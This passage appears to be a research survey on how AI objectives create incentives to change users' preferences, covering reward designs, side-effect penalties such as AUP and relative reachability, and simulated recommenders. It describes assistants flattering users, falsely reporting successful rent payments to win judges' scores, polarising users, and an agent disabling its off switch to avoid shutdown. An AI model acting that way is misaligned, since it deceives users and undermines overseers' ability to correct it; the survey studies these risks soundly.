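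Under the initial reward objective, the user's later opinions don't count, so the system gains nothing by changing them. This protects Bob if he starts with ordinary views. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the developer learns his preferences, the best policy keeps him one, and would convert him back if he stopped believing by chance. Retraining the reward model from time to time may not help, since a man kept in that state will ask to stay in it. The objective fails differently for Derek, whose initial ambition leads him to rate life as a poet highly. The system pushes him into that life and keeps him there, and his misery doesn't affect the score.

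Final reward has the opposite fault, because it favours converting Bob even with a horizon of one step. The converted Bob looks back and scores what happened at 100, while an unconverted Bob would have scored inaction at 10. Carroll and colleagues think standard preference training resembles this objective, because judges compare replies after reading them. In this interpretation, each word of a reply is a step that may change the judge, who scores the whole reply after reaching the end. They admit that this stretches the idea of preference change somewhat, and it requires the judge to return to the same frame of mind before each new reply. If a whole reply counts as one step, the same training looks more like myopic reward.

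How a developer collects ratings therefore helps determine the objective. A thumbs-up after every reply gives something close to real-time reward, a single rating at the end of a conversation gives final reward, and a model of the user's wishes learned in advance gives initial reward. In each case, any incentive to change people applies to whoever does the rating. If a paid annotator rates someone else's conversation, training directly rewards replies that win over the annotator, and the user changes only to the extent that the same replies also influence her. These matches are idealised because they assume that the system can infer each rater's cognitive state from what it observes, that people in the same state change in the same way, and that training covers enough of these states. Otherwise the learned reward blends the opinions of many people in different states.

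Constrained real-time reward allows only policies under which the person's cognitive states evolve exactly as they would under inaction. This amounts to the change penalty R = r − λ × d with an infinite λ. In most of the examples, the only policy left is to do nothing. A tutor under this constraint couldn't teach anything that altered how a student judges explanations.

A finite penalty is less drastic. Suppose the developer subtracts λ for every step that Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist. Each of those steps then gives a reward of 100 − λ. If λ is at least 90, this is no more than the reward for leaving him alone, so the system never makes up the initial loss. If she instead applies a single penalty when he changes, it must exceed 90H − 200 to remove the incentive, and this threshold grows without limit as the horizon H lengthens.

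ParetoUD is the only one of the eight built to allow influence when it is clearly welcome. Its main condition, unambiguous desirability, requires that

EU_θ(policy) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every θ in Θ,

where EU_θ is the expected total if a person in state θ rated every step. Among the policies that pass, the system picks one that is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other passing policy is better by some θ and at least as good by all the rest. Taylor, for example, can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The undecided Taylor, the cook and the teacher all think that staying stuck is the worst outcome, so the system may encourage either career.

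This condition could separate the two replies that a simple penalty could not. A lesson for the student with the faulty program passes if she would rate it above silence both before and after learning from it. Flattery fails if a student who understood her mistake would object to it. But the user must approve of a reply in every cognitive state that the system could produce, including states that nobody should want to produce. If some other reply could make the student hate being taught, the lesson can fail because she would object to it in that state. The developer also has to know how users would rate replies in all these states, perhaps by asking people already in similar ones.

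Carroll and colleagues doubt that any rule based only on the ratings can work in every case. In their example, Diana is lying tired on the sofa, scrolling through bad news, and a digital personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she rates being nudged −100 and being left alone 10. Once energised, she rates further nudges 100 and being left alone −100. The ratings and transitions are the same as in Bob's case. Many people would approve of nudging Diana and disapprove of converting Bob, yet any rule that uses only states, transitions and ratings must treat the two cases alike. The penalty of 90 points per step that prevents Bob's conversion also stops the trainer from nudging Diana.

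One reply is that the models leave out something relevant, such as the fact that Bob ends up with false beliefs. Carroll and colleagues accept that a fuller description could distinguish the cases, but doubt that designers can collect everything relevant in practice. A penalty that treats Bob and Diana differently therefore needs information about their welfare that their ratings do not contain.

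### What the cognitive state leaves out

θ contains only what affects a person's evaluations, so harmless changes in description alone don't alter it. Moving the woman's coffee from "food" to "leisure" in her budget file leaves θ the same, provided she would rate every possible action just as before. Counting one fact under three names isn't a problem either, because the test for influence is whether the distribution of cognitive states differs from the natural one, regardless of how many items differ. But a penalty must have a size, and measuring the distance between two cognitive states again requires choosing features and weights.

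For the same reason, a developer who penalised only influence on θ would miss some harms. The unnoticed rent payment to the wrong account changes s but not θ, so only a reward that correctly evaluated s′ would reflect it. If the user relies on the assistant for so long that she forgets how to make a budget, but still judges its replies as she always did, her loss of skill isn't a change in θ either.

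Yet θ can also change when a person's preferences hardly seem to. A man who has just eaten breakfast no longer wants his assistant to serve it. Carroll and colleagues would generally not count this as a change in his reward function, nor would they count a change of mind that comes only from learning new facts. But they define the reward function as whatever the best available method learns about a person's current evaluations, and such methods mostly fail to separate preferences from appetite, mood and belief. A penalty on measured changes in θ would therefore punish an assistant for serving breakfast or correcting a user's mistaken belief.

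### Ignoring reward that flows through the user

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses causal influence diagrams to study why an objective makes influence useful. Arrows in these diagrams show what affects what, and they never form a loop. Decision nodes represent what the system chooses, utility nodes represent the reward it receives, and structure nodes represent everything else. In the paper's example, a recommender chooses posts, the posts affect the user's opinions, and both affect how often the user clicks.

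A system has an instrumental control incentive over a variable X if, under every optimal policy, its expected utility would change were X alone to respond as though the system had acted in some other way. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) explains this as asking whether it would matter if the system could choose its effect on X separately from all its other effects. When there is a single decision, a diagram allows such an incentive if and only if a chain of arrows runs from the decision through X to the utility. The recommender's diagram has such a chain, from posts through opinions to clicks. A chain doesn't guarantee the incentive, because the actual strength of the effects may make it vanish.

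Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, use this result to design objectives that break the chain. They call part of the environment "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and deliberate action can easily damage it. A person's political beliefs may be an example. Write a for the system's action, ā for a default action, and Z for the delicate state. The system then maximises

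U(a, Z_ā),

the utility of action a calculated as if the delicate state had developed as it would have done after ā. The action can still change Z in reality, but the system gets no credit for reward that arrives by that route.

In a toy test, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 point. The short way earns 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent can push the person into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and collects 10. When the person's position is the delicate state, held fixed at "on the path", the short way appears to earn nothing, so the agent walks round and collects 1. The agent won't move the person for gain, but it will take the short way if a random error has already sent the person into the river.

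The same feature causes trouble with flattery. The invented scores below are again for the student who guessed wrongly about her program. They show how she would rate each reply if her understanding were fixed, either as it was before the reply or as the plain answer would have left it.

| Reply | Learned score | Understanding fixed as before the reply | Understanding fixed as after the plain answer |
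|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering | 2.0 | 1.7 | 0.5 |
| Plain | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Good lesson | 1.8 | 0.8 | 1.2 |

With her understanding fixed as before, flattery still scores highest because it mostly appeals to a belief she already held. The objective removes the reward for planting a false belief but not for agreeing with one. If the default is an honest answer, she rates the flattery as someone who knows the belief is false, and the lesson scores highest. Farquhar and colleagues consider a trustworthy default policy the most principled choice and a fixed state a rougher substitute. Unlike a change penalty, neither version lowers the lesson's score for changing her a great deal.

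A drawback of path-specific objectives is that they ignore side effects. Farquhar and colleagues say that such an objective is safe only if the delicate state is "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. They know of no general way to prove that a system is stable, though a single bad outcome can show that it isn't. Their recommender simulation was not stable, because they assumed that users grow more interested in whatever topic the system shows them. Training with path-specific objectives slowed the drift in users' preferences with little loss of accuracy, but didn't stop it, and even random recommendations caused some drift. (A later section describes a recommender that is penalised for such drift.)

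Derek's case shows the same gap. Holding his preferences fixed at their starting point gives initial reward, and holding them to their natural course gives something close to natural-shifts reward. The assistant pushes him into poetry under both. His unhappiness earns it no reward, so by the graphical test it has no incentive to control his feelings, but every optimal policy makes him unhappy. Carroll and colleagues include such by-products in their definition of an influence incentive for this reason. A developer worried about Derek needs some penalty on outcomes, even after removing every reward that depends on his state.

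Path-specific objectives are also hard to calculate. The developer needs to know how the student would rate the flattery if her understanding had developed as it would have after a different reply, but she can't receive both replies at once. Farquhar and colleagues note that these quantities cannot in general be determined by experiment, except for effects within a single step. They can be calculated in a simulation, but only if the simulated student reacts as a real one would.

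The results about influence have similar limits. Carroll and colleagues assume that the designer already knows every reward function, how the system changes people, and what counts as inaction. Their toy cases prove by example that each objective can fail, but they don't show how often it fails with real users. The results also describe optimal policies, whereas the KL term keeps a real assistant fairly close to its base model, so it may never try the replies that influence would require.

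### Judges who see only part of what happened

So far, the raters have known what the system did. A rater who sees only part of it can give a bad outcome a high score even if her preferences haven't changed. Carroll and colleagues list flattery, an authoritative tone and hiding information among the ways preference training may teach a language model to win over annotators. They cite 2024 work by Lang and others on this kind of deception.

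A hypothetical example shows why hiding information can increase an assistant's reward. An assistant sets up rent payments, and a judge reads only its closing message and believes whatever it says. A successful payment is worth 10 points and a failed one −10. Without checking, 80% of payments succeed. Checking raises this to 95% but loses 1 point for the delay.

| What the assistant does | Judge's average score | True average value |
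|---|---|---|
| Doesn't check, reports failures | 6 | 6 |
| Doesn't check, always reports success | 10 | 6 |
| Checks, reports failures | 8 | 8 |

Training on the judge's scores favours the assistant that always reports success, even over the one that does better work.

The result depends on what the judge believes about the assistant. Suppose she knew that it always reports success and that one payment in five fails. She would then give its message 6 points, and hiding failures would gain nothing. In general, if o is what the judge sees and she scores it at the true expected value given o, then

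average of E[value | o] = E[value],

so no choice of what to show her can raise her average score above the truth. Concealment pays only when the judge is wrong about how often such messages conceal something.

A reward model can give wrong scores even if the judge's labels were right when she gave them. If an earlier assistant reported success only when the payment had gone through, the judge was right to score those messages 10, and the reward model learned to do the same. When the new assistant starts reporting success whether or not the payment went through, the reward model still gives 10. New labels correct this only if judges find out about the failed payments. A later section describes experiments on whether real judges make such mistakes.

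Carroll and colleagues mention an objective that rates each step by how the person would judge it if her beliefs were correct. This removes the reward for deceiving her, but using it requires knowing what the correct beliefs are.

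## Side-effect penalties and the choice of what to compare with

To use the formula R = r − λ × d, a developer must choose which baseline to compare the user's state with and how to measure the distance between them. Researchers first studied these choices while trying to prevent robots from causing side effects. A side effect is a change that an agent makes while pursuing a goal that doesn't require it, such as breaking a vase on the shortest path across a room.

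Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract β × d from the agent's reward at every step, where β plays the role of λ. They preferred a penalty to a ban because some tasks require irreversible changes, such as breaking eggs to make an omelette. With a suitable β, the reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty for breaking the eggs, but the few seconds saved by walking into the vase don't outweigh the penalty for breaking it. This works only if the reward is much larger for intended changes than for side effects. A reward model that scores flattery slightly above a good lesson doesn't meet this condition, so the choice of baseline and measure matters more when the penalty applies to changes in users.

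### The starting state, inaction and stepwise inaction

The simplest baseline is the starting state. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a gridworld, a small board on which an agent moves one square at a time. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person, who eats it, while the agent only has to reach a square elsewhere. Eating the sushi permanently changes the world from its starting state, whoever causes it. With two of the three distance measures they tried, the agent took the dish off the belt, which they call interference.

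Users also change on their own. A grieving woman will probably feel better in a year, and a teenager will outgrow some of his opinions. An assistant that is penalised whenever they change from their starting states could earn more reward by keeping the woman sad and the teenager's opinions fixed.

The inaction baseline is the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing from the start. Carroll and colleagues make the same comparison when they define influence as a departure from a person's natural reward evolution. This baseline removes the agent's reason to take the sushi, since the person would have eaten it anyway, but it creates a new problem. In another gridworld, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before the vase falls and breaks. The vase would have broken without the agent, so the agent is penalised at every step that the vase stays whole. With most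 measures, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt, which Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting.

Stepwise inaction compares the actual state with the state that would have resulted if the agent had replaced only its last action with doing nothing. The agent is therefore penalised for each change once, when it makes it. An invented example shows the difference. An assistant teaches a student in the first of ten turns. The lesson earns 1.8, and the assistant loses 0.3 for each turn in which her understanding differs from the baseline.

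| What the assistant does | Total with inaction baseline | Total with stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|
| Teaches her and leaves it there | 1.8 − 10 × 0.3 = −1.2 | 1.8 − 0.3 = 1.5 |
| Teaches her, then confuses her again in the next turn | 1.8 − 0.3 = 1.5 | 1.8 − 0.3 − 0.3 = 1.2 |

Stepwise inaction removes the reason to undo good results, but it also removes a reason to repair bad ones. Suppose the assistant misinforms the student in the first turn. With the inaction baseline, correcting her ends the penalty. With stepwise inaction, the false belief is now part of the baseline, so the correction is penalised as another change.

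A comparison after a single action can also miss delayed effects. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) describes an agent that will be off for good unless it disables its off switch within two steps. Suppose the penalty depends on a goal that gives 1 point for each step the agent stays on, discounted by a factor of 0.996 per step. Disabling the switch now makes that goal worth 1 / (1 − 0.996) = 250. Doing nothing now and disabling the switch at the next step makes it worth 249. The measured change is therefore only 1, although an agent that kept doing nothing would soon be off, and the goal would be worth almost nothing.

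Both groups solve this by simulating two futures in which the agent does nothing further, one starting from the actual state and one from the baseline. For an assistant that recommends a loan, the simulation would have to run until repayments begin and predict what the borrower does on her own in the meantime.

Doing nothing can be a bad standard of comparison. Krakovna and colleagues imagine an agent driving on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment means a crash. Measured against a crash, spilling coffee in the car adds no penalty. Similarly, if a user asks how to treat a burn and silence would leave her with a scar, an assistant would get no penalty for poor advice that leaves the same scar. A better default for the driver is to follow the road, and for an assistant perhaps to give a plain, honest answer, but nobody has defined a good default for every task.

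According to Turner and colleagues, each baseline assumes something different about how the world comes to suit people's goals: that it already does at the start, that it will if left alone, or that other people and processes keep adjusting it in response to the agent. None of these assumptions is safe for a user, who may start in debt, fall further into debt when left alone, and respond to bad advice by following it. A designer can replace the single baseline with a set of acceptable changes, as some of the recommender systems in the next section do.

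### Reachable states and attainable goals

Once a designer has a baseline, she needs a distance. One candidate is how hard it would be to get back. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of state y from state x as

R(x; y) = the highest achievable expected value of γ^N,

where N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y, and γ is a number just below or equal to 1. With γ = 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of 0.90, and an unreachable one has 0. The unreachability measure is 1 − R(actual; baseline).

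This measure takes its maximum value of 1 after any irreversible change, so the penalty for breaking a hundred vases is the same as for breaking one. In a third gridworld, a box blocks the agent's way. The agent can push the box into a corner, where it is stuck forever, or take a slightly longer route and push it aside. Neither push allows an exact return to the start, because the agent ends up on the other side of the box. Both routes therefore received the same penalty, and the agent took the shorter one. A chatbot would have this problem with every message, because a user who has read a reply can't return exactly to their earlier state.

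Relative reachability instead asks how much the agent has reduced access to all the other states:

d = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(baseline; s) − R(actual; s), 0),

where the sum runs over every state s and |S| is the number of states. A box in the corner rules out every state in which the box is somewhere else, so this push costs more, and the agent took the longer route.

Attainable utility preservation (AUP), the method of Turner and colleagues, replaces states with goals. The designer supplies a list of auxiliary goals besides the real task. Qᵢ(s, a) is the total discounted reward that the agent could still earn on goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal as well as possible. With ∅ for doing nothing, the method uses

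PENALTY(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

SCALE(s) = Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s).

The vertical bars make the penalty for gaining an ability as large as the penalty for losing one, whereas relative reachability penalises only losses. Turner and colleagues chose this with shutdown in mind. An agent that is about to be switched off can achieve nothing, so disabling its off switch increases its abilities, and a penalty on losses alone wouldn't discourage that.

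They tested this in five gridworlds with 30 randomly generated auxiliary goals. In four of the gridworlds, the agent should complete its task without causing a particular side effect. In the fifth, an off-switch test, it should accept shutdown and leave the task unfinished.

| Penalty | Doesn't wedge a crate in a corner | Doesn't bump into a person | Leaves the off switch alone | Doesn't return a rescued vase to the belt | Doesn't block a pallet on its way to a person |
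|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| AUP, stepwise inaction | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AUP, starting state | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| AUP, inaction | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| AUP, losses only | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Relative reachability, inaction, losses only | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |

An agent without a penalty passed the last two tests, so a badly chosen penalty caused the failures there. Turner and colleagues expect relative reachability to pass all five tests if it uses stepwise inaction and counts gains as well as losses. Krakovna and colleagues later combined relative reachability with stepwise inaction, and the combination passed their sushi, vase and box tests. In these experiments, the baseline and the treatment of gains mattered more than whether the penalty was based on states or goals.

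It is surprising that the random goals prevented side effects, because none of them was about crates or people. As few as five were enough. Turner and colleagues think this is because the ability to achieve one goal is linked to the ability to achieve others. For example, breaking a machine interferes with every goal that requires it.

λ still has to be right, however. Reaching the target square ended the episode and made every auxiliary goal unattainable, so the penalty equalled the scale, and the reward for finishing was 1 − λ. When λ was above 1, the agent never finished its task.

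### Gains, losses and changes of description

We can apply these measures to a user by asking what she, rather than the agent, could still achieve. Suppose we score a student on three abilities, each by her chance of success. The assistant taught her to find bugs but wrote so much of her code that she is now worse at writing her own.

| Ability | After inaction | After the assistant acts | Change | Loss |
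|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a bug | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Explaining her program | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Writing code without help | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Average | | | 0.27 | 0.13 |

If the assistant had taught her to find bugs without weakening her coding, averaging all changes would still give a penalty of 0.13, while averaging only losses would give 0. Counting every change therefore penalises teaching. In the first section's example, counting only losses would reduce the lesson's d from 4 to about 0, so the lesson would keep its full score of 1.8. The flattery would still be penalised for any harm that the measure can detect.

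Subtracting losses from gains would give 0 here, as if nothing had happened to her. Empowerment, a measure of how much control an agent's actions give it over future states, has a similar fault. Krakovna and colleagues point out that if an agent replaced the sushi on the belt with a vase, its empowerment could stay the same, so a penalty on lost empowerment would not apply when the agent destroyed the vase.

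The case for penalising gains is also weaker for users than for agents. Krakovna and colleagues found that, with an inaction baseline, penalising only losses led the agent to disable its off switch, while penalising all changes did not. They add that penalising all changes can hinder desirable ones. The gain that led the agent to avoid shutdown was in its own abilities. An assistant gains abilities if it talks a woman into handing over her bank password, but the woman gains them if it teaches her to budget. A designer could therefore penalise only losses in the user's abilities but all changes in the assistant's.

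Measures of ability also depend less on how the designer describes the world. The number of changed features varies with the designer's vocabulary, as the second section showed, but a woman's chance of getting through a day's work does not. If the assistant moves her coffee from "food" to "leisure" in the budget file, none of her abilities change and the penalty is 0. If it sends her rent to the wrong account, her chance of keeping her home falls, so the penalty rises even though nothing in her has changed.

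However, this holds only relative to a chosen list of goals. If the designer writes one goal for each word in the file, the dependence on vocabulary returns. Relative reachability counts every state instead. Renaming the states doesn't change it, but dividing them more finely can. Suppose the designer distinguishes four situations the woman could be in next year, and a reply completely rules out one of them. The measure is 1/4, or 0.25. If the designer splits the lost situation into three versions that differ only trivially, the measure becomes 3/6, or 0.5. If one of the remaining situations is split into three instead, it becomes 1/6, or 0.17.

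Random goals don't help, because Turner and colleagues generate each one by giving every state a random number, which again requires a list of states. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting states differently, with weights learned from human feedback. This would prevent trivial splits from mattering, but it would also rely on human judges again, and their errors are part of the reason for having a penalty.

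The ratio of PENALTY to SCALE also depends on the units used to value the goals. In the student's case, PENALTY is 0.8 and SCALE is 0.5 + 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.9, so the ratio is 0.42. Adding 1 to the value of every goal in every situation would not change what she can achieve or which actions are best, but it would raise SCALE to 4.9 and lower the ratio to 0.16. Turner and colleagues prove that such shifts have no effect if SCALE is instead the penalty of some mild reference action. Even then, multiplying one goal's values by ten gives that goal ten times the influence.

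### Effects on what other people can do

In their original form, relative reachability and AUP measure only the agent's own abilities. These can differ from the abilities of the people around it. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022), in *Be Considerate*, therefore add a term to the agent's reward for how well others will do after it has finished. They give three versions of the term: the average of the others' expected returns, the return of whoever would do worst, and a version that counts only losses. The last uses

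min(V(s′), V(s₀)),

where V(s₀) is the other person's expected return from the starting state and V(s′) is the expected return from the state that the agent leaves behind. The agent loses reward for making things worse but earns nothing for making them better.

In one test, an agent cooks with peanuts in a shared kitchen, and the next cook is allergic to them. An agent that accounts only for its own ability to cook there again takes one extra step to clean up, but the next cook still can't use the kitchen. An agent that accounts for the next cook's abilities takes two steps to disinfect it. In another test, a tall agent that accounts only for its own abilities returns the salt to a top shelf, where a shorter cook needs an extra step to get it.

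The weight the agent gives to other people determines who gets left out. When an agent had to put back the key to a mail room, with a weight of 1 it chose the nearest hook, which 40% of later users could reach. With a weight of 5, 80% could reach the key, and with a weight of 25, everyone could. Counting only losses can also stop the agent from making a change that would help most people. In a test with a shared doll, an agent that averaged everyone's returns left the doll near most of the players. An agent that counted only losses left it where it was, because moving it would have inconvenienced one player.

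Alamdari and colleagues admit that the term can do harm if the agent wrongly estimates what others value, and that people's rewards may be on different scales. They also assume that the others follow fixed policies and act only after the agent has finished. In their tests, the agent can make the kitchen unusable but can't change what anyone wants to cook, so the tests leave out the kind of influence that Carroll and colleagues study.

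### Effects on what people know or believe

A measure of what someone could achieve by acting as well as possible does not account for false beliefs. If a student misunderstands her program, her best action is still to fix the real error, and she is physically able to do so. The misunderstanding therefore doesn't change her best achievable result. To capture the harm, a penalty must be based on a prediction of what she will actually do.

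Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith (2023), in *Epistemic Side Effects*, do this by replacing V(s) with V(h, s), the expected return of a person who has observed history h when the actual state is s. The person chooses actions based on h, but the results of those actions depend on s. They tested a robot that uses a kitchen before a person does, where the person can't see inside closed cupboards and hasn't watched the robot. The table shows how much reward the person lost under each method.

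| Situation | No penalty | Penalty that assumes she sees everything | Penalty based on what she has seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot may move the dishes she needs | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Robot may move the utensils she needs | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Robot may move the dishes, and she checks only one cupboard | She can't finish | 0 | 0 |
| Robot may knock over a wet-floor sign | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Robot may leave expired food in view | 8 | 8 | 0 |

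The wet-floor sign is the clearest example of why beliefs matter. The floor is equally wet with or without the sign, but without it the person doesn't know the floor is wet, so they walk on and slip.

In the expired-food test, the penalty leads the robot to close a cupboard so that the person doesn't see the food, eat it and become ill. This protects her by keeping her from learning something true. An assistant trained in the same way could withhold facts from a user whenever it predicted that she would misuse them. It would also have no reason to avoid telling her something false if that improved her results. Klassen and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't directly penalise causing false beliefs, only the losses that follow. Anyone who thinks the deceived businessman's life went badly would need a separate penalty term for deception.

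Penalising every change in belief isn't a solution either because, as Klassen and colleagues note, keeping someone's beliefs stable may be undesirable if the world is changing. When a landlord raises a woman's rent, such a penalty would discourage the assistant from telling her. Klassen and colleagues also list the lack of psychologically accurate models of belief as an open problem. In standard logical models, people believe everything that follows from their beliefs, but real people miss inferences, forget things and hold conflicting views.

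### Reading preferences from the state of the world

All these methods need some account of what people value. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, propose inferring some of what people value from how they have left their surroundings. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives the example of a robot that can reach its goal by a paved path or across a carpet. If the carpet is untrodden, people must have been avoiding it, and the robot can infer that it should avoid it too.

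The original method had to consider every past that could have led to the present state, which is feasible only in gridworlds. Lindner, Shah and colleagues (*Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, 2021) instead trained models to simulate human actions backwards in time. Given a single state, their algorithm could reproduce a specific skill in the MuJoCo physics simulator.

A person's own state is weaker evidence of her preferences than the state of her carpet. Her debts don't show that she likes debt, because she may have had no better option. If an assistant has already talked her into something, her present state partly reflects the assistant's influence. Because Shah's method uses the starting state as its baseline, Krakovna and colleagues also expect it to cause interference when the world is changing.

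### From gridworlds to people and language-model agents

Gridworld tests can show that a penalty creates a bad incentive, as the sushi and vase tests do convincingly, but they can't show that a penalty would protect a person, because they leave out most of the difficulty. Krakovna and colleagues gave the agent a perfect model of what would happen if it did nothing. They also chose β separately for each penalty and test, using a performance score that was hidden from the agent and included the harm in question. A developer who had such a score for users wouldn't need the penalty. In the kitchen tests, Klassen and colleagues wrote the person's possible policies by hand. No gridworld experiment described here involved a real person, so none can show whether a student's abilities would rise or fall after a reply, or which abilities matter most to her.

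*AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) argues that existing impact measures are limited to fairly simple environments because they require an agent to observe the state of the world. According to Alamdari and colleagues, though, Turner and others used AUP with a single learned auxiliary goal, and it avoided side effects well in SafeLife, a more complicated simulated environment. Still, the program has access to SafeLife's states, but it would not have access to a user's beliefs and skills.

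Penalties of this kind have been little used to train language-model agents. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), earlier work on the harmful effects of agents' tools mostly tested finished models or used guards to block risky actions from outside. The paper's own experiments trained agents on examples of actions to avoid. None of the agents learned to ask which contact a user meant when the request was ambiguous, so punishing a wrong action evidently does not teach an agent what to do instead.

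The closest recent descendant of AUP is a method by Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*. It works while an agent is in use, not during training. The agent proposes several actions, always including a cautious one such as deferring to a human. Other models or programs, called overseers, score each proposal, and the system chooses the action with the highest value of

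U(s, a) − λ × Σ |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀)|,

where U is the agent's own score, qᵢ is the score from overseer i and a₀ is the cautious action. The scores can come from any source, so nobody has to calculate what is attainable. But because the formula uses absolute differences, an action that an overseer rates far above the cautious one costs as much as an action it rates far below.

After each step, the system adjusts λ by η × (ℓ − α), where η is the step size, α is the rate of harm the developer will accept, and ℓ is 1 if harm occurred and 0 otherwise. With η = 0.1 and α = 0.05, one harmful step raises λ by 0.095 and each harmless step lowers it by 0.005, so 19 harmless steps cancel one harmful step. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run rate of harm stays at or below the target, provided that enough caution eventually makes the agent safe. On MACHIAVELLI, a set of text-based games that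 records ethical violations, the method substantially reduced violations, kept violation rates close to their targets, and preserved the agent's reward. Overman and Bayati also report similar control over a coding agent designed to misbehave.

MACHIAVELLI records violations automatically, but harm to a user may stay hidden for months. If an assistant leaves a woman wrongly believing that she can afford a car, and nobody finds out until she misses a payment, the system will record ℓ = 0 for that conversation and become slightly less cautious.

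## Simulated recommender systems that penalise preference shifts

A recommender system chooses which articles, videos or posts to show someone, usually to maximise clicks. These items can change what the person likes, much as a chatbot's reply can change what a student believes. Recommenders are easier to simulate than chatbots because they only pick items from a list and count clicks. Researchers have used these simulations to test whether a system learns to change its users' preferences to get more reward, and whether penalising those changes stops it.

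### A recommender that learns to polarise its users

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) use the term "user tampering" for a recommender manipulating people's opinions to increase their later engagement. They define a recommender as exploiting user tampering if it sometimes makes a recommendation that it would not have learned to make, under the same training, if recommendations had no effect on later preferences.

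Their simulated recommender showed each user 30 political articles one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earned 1 point per click. It counted recommendations and clicks for each source, but had no access to the user's actual chances of clicking. A "strong left" user began with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking a centrist or right-wing one. Some studies have found that exposure to opposing views can deepen polarisation, so in the simulation each right-wing article tended to raise a left-wing user's chance of clicking left-wing ones, up to a limit of 75%. Right-wing users reacted to left-wing articles in the same way.

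Suppose each right-wing article shown to the strong-left user multiplies her chance of clicking a left-wing article by 1.1. If the recommender shows her only left-wing articles, it can expect 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks. If it starts with seven right-wing articles, it can expect only 0.7 clicks from them, but they raise her chance of clicking a left-wing article to the limit of 0.75. Showing her left-wing articles for the other 23 then adds an expected 17.25 clicks, for a total of about 18.

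Kasirzadeh and Evans trained the recommender by Q-learning, which estimates the long-run reward of each action through trial and error. It learned to spend roughly the first quarter of the session identifying which side a user was on. It then showed mostly articles from the opposite side in the second quarter, and articles the user now agreed with more strongly in the second half. It did the same with four users who were not used in training. It gave the centrist user mostly centrist articles, since nothing in the simulation could polarise him.

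A much simpler program earned similar rewards by recommending articles at random for the first ten, then staying with the most successful source. Tampering therefore brought little extra reward, yet training repeatedly produced it. The experiment shows that a standard algorithm can find such a strategy where one exists, but not that one exists on real platforms, because the experimenters wrote the polarisation rule themselves. They also chose a basic form of Q-learning because it provably converges to the best policy, while the deep-learning versions used commercially are not guaranteed to.

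Clicks also don't reliably show how a user's preferences have changed. Kasirzadeh and Evans imagine two students, Alice and Bob, who have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice clicked because she is interested in politics, and Bob because his friends were in the cover photos. Their user records are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. If Alice had started out like Bob and the recommender had made her interested in politics, a penalty computed from her click history could have missed the change.

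### Changing users and replacing them

A recommender can also make its audience easier to please by driving some people away. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) uses "auto-induced distributional shift" to mean any change in an algorithm's input data that its own behaviour causes. For a recommender, this includes changes in what its users like and in who its users are.

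A penalty based on average preferences would confuse changes in users' preferences with changes in who the users are. Suppose 50 moderate users rate inflammatory articles 2 out of 10 and 50 extreme users rate them 8. If the moderates leave in disgust, the average rating rises from 5 to 8 although nobody's opinion has changed. A developer may have good reasons to care about losing them, but a penalty for changing people's preferences has to track each user's preferences over time.

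Krueger and colleagues simulated a news recommender in which showing an article made users more interested in its topic, and users who disliked what they saw became less likely to return. The recommender's task was only to predict the next click. The study compared ordinary training with population-based training, in which 20 recommenders learn side by side and copies of the best regularly replace the worst. Population-based training produced accurate predictions sooner, but users' interests and the user base also changed faster. It caused more change than ordinary training among recommenders with an accuracy above 60% but less among those below that, so a safety test on a weak recommender could miss a problem that would appear in a better one.

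Both methods had the same objective, so a developer can't judge the risk from the stated objective alone. In a smaller test, one action reduced the learner's reward by half a point immediately and added a full point at the next step. A learner trained to maximise only the current step's reward should avoid this action. It nearly always did with ordinary training, but it often took the action with population-based training. A Q-learner trained only on immediate reward also kept taking it in three of five runs.

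Krueger and colleagues tried rotating the learners between copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from changes it had made. This worked in the small tests but not in the news recommender. They also distinguish removing an incentive to change people's preferences from creating an incentive to preserve them. They say the first is often better, since people should be able to change their minds in response to good arguments. A change penalty creates an incentive to preserve preferences.

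### Estimating preferences from clicks

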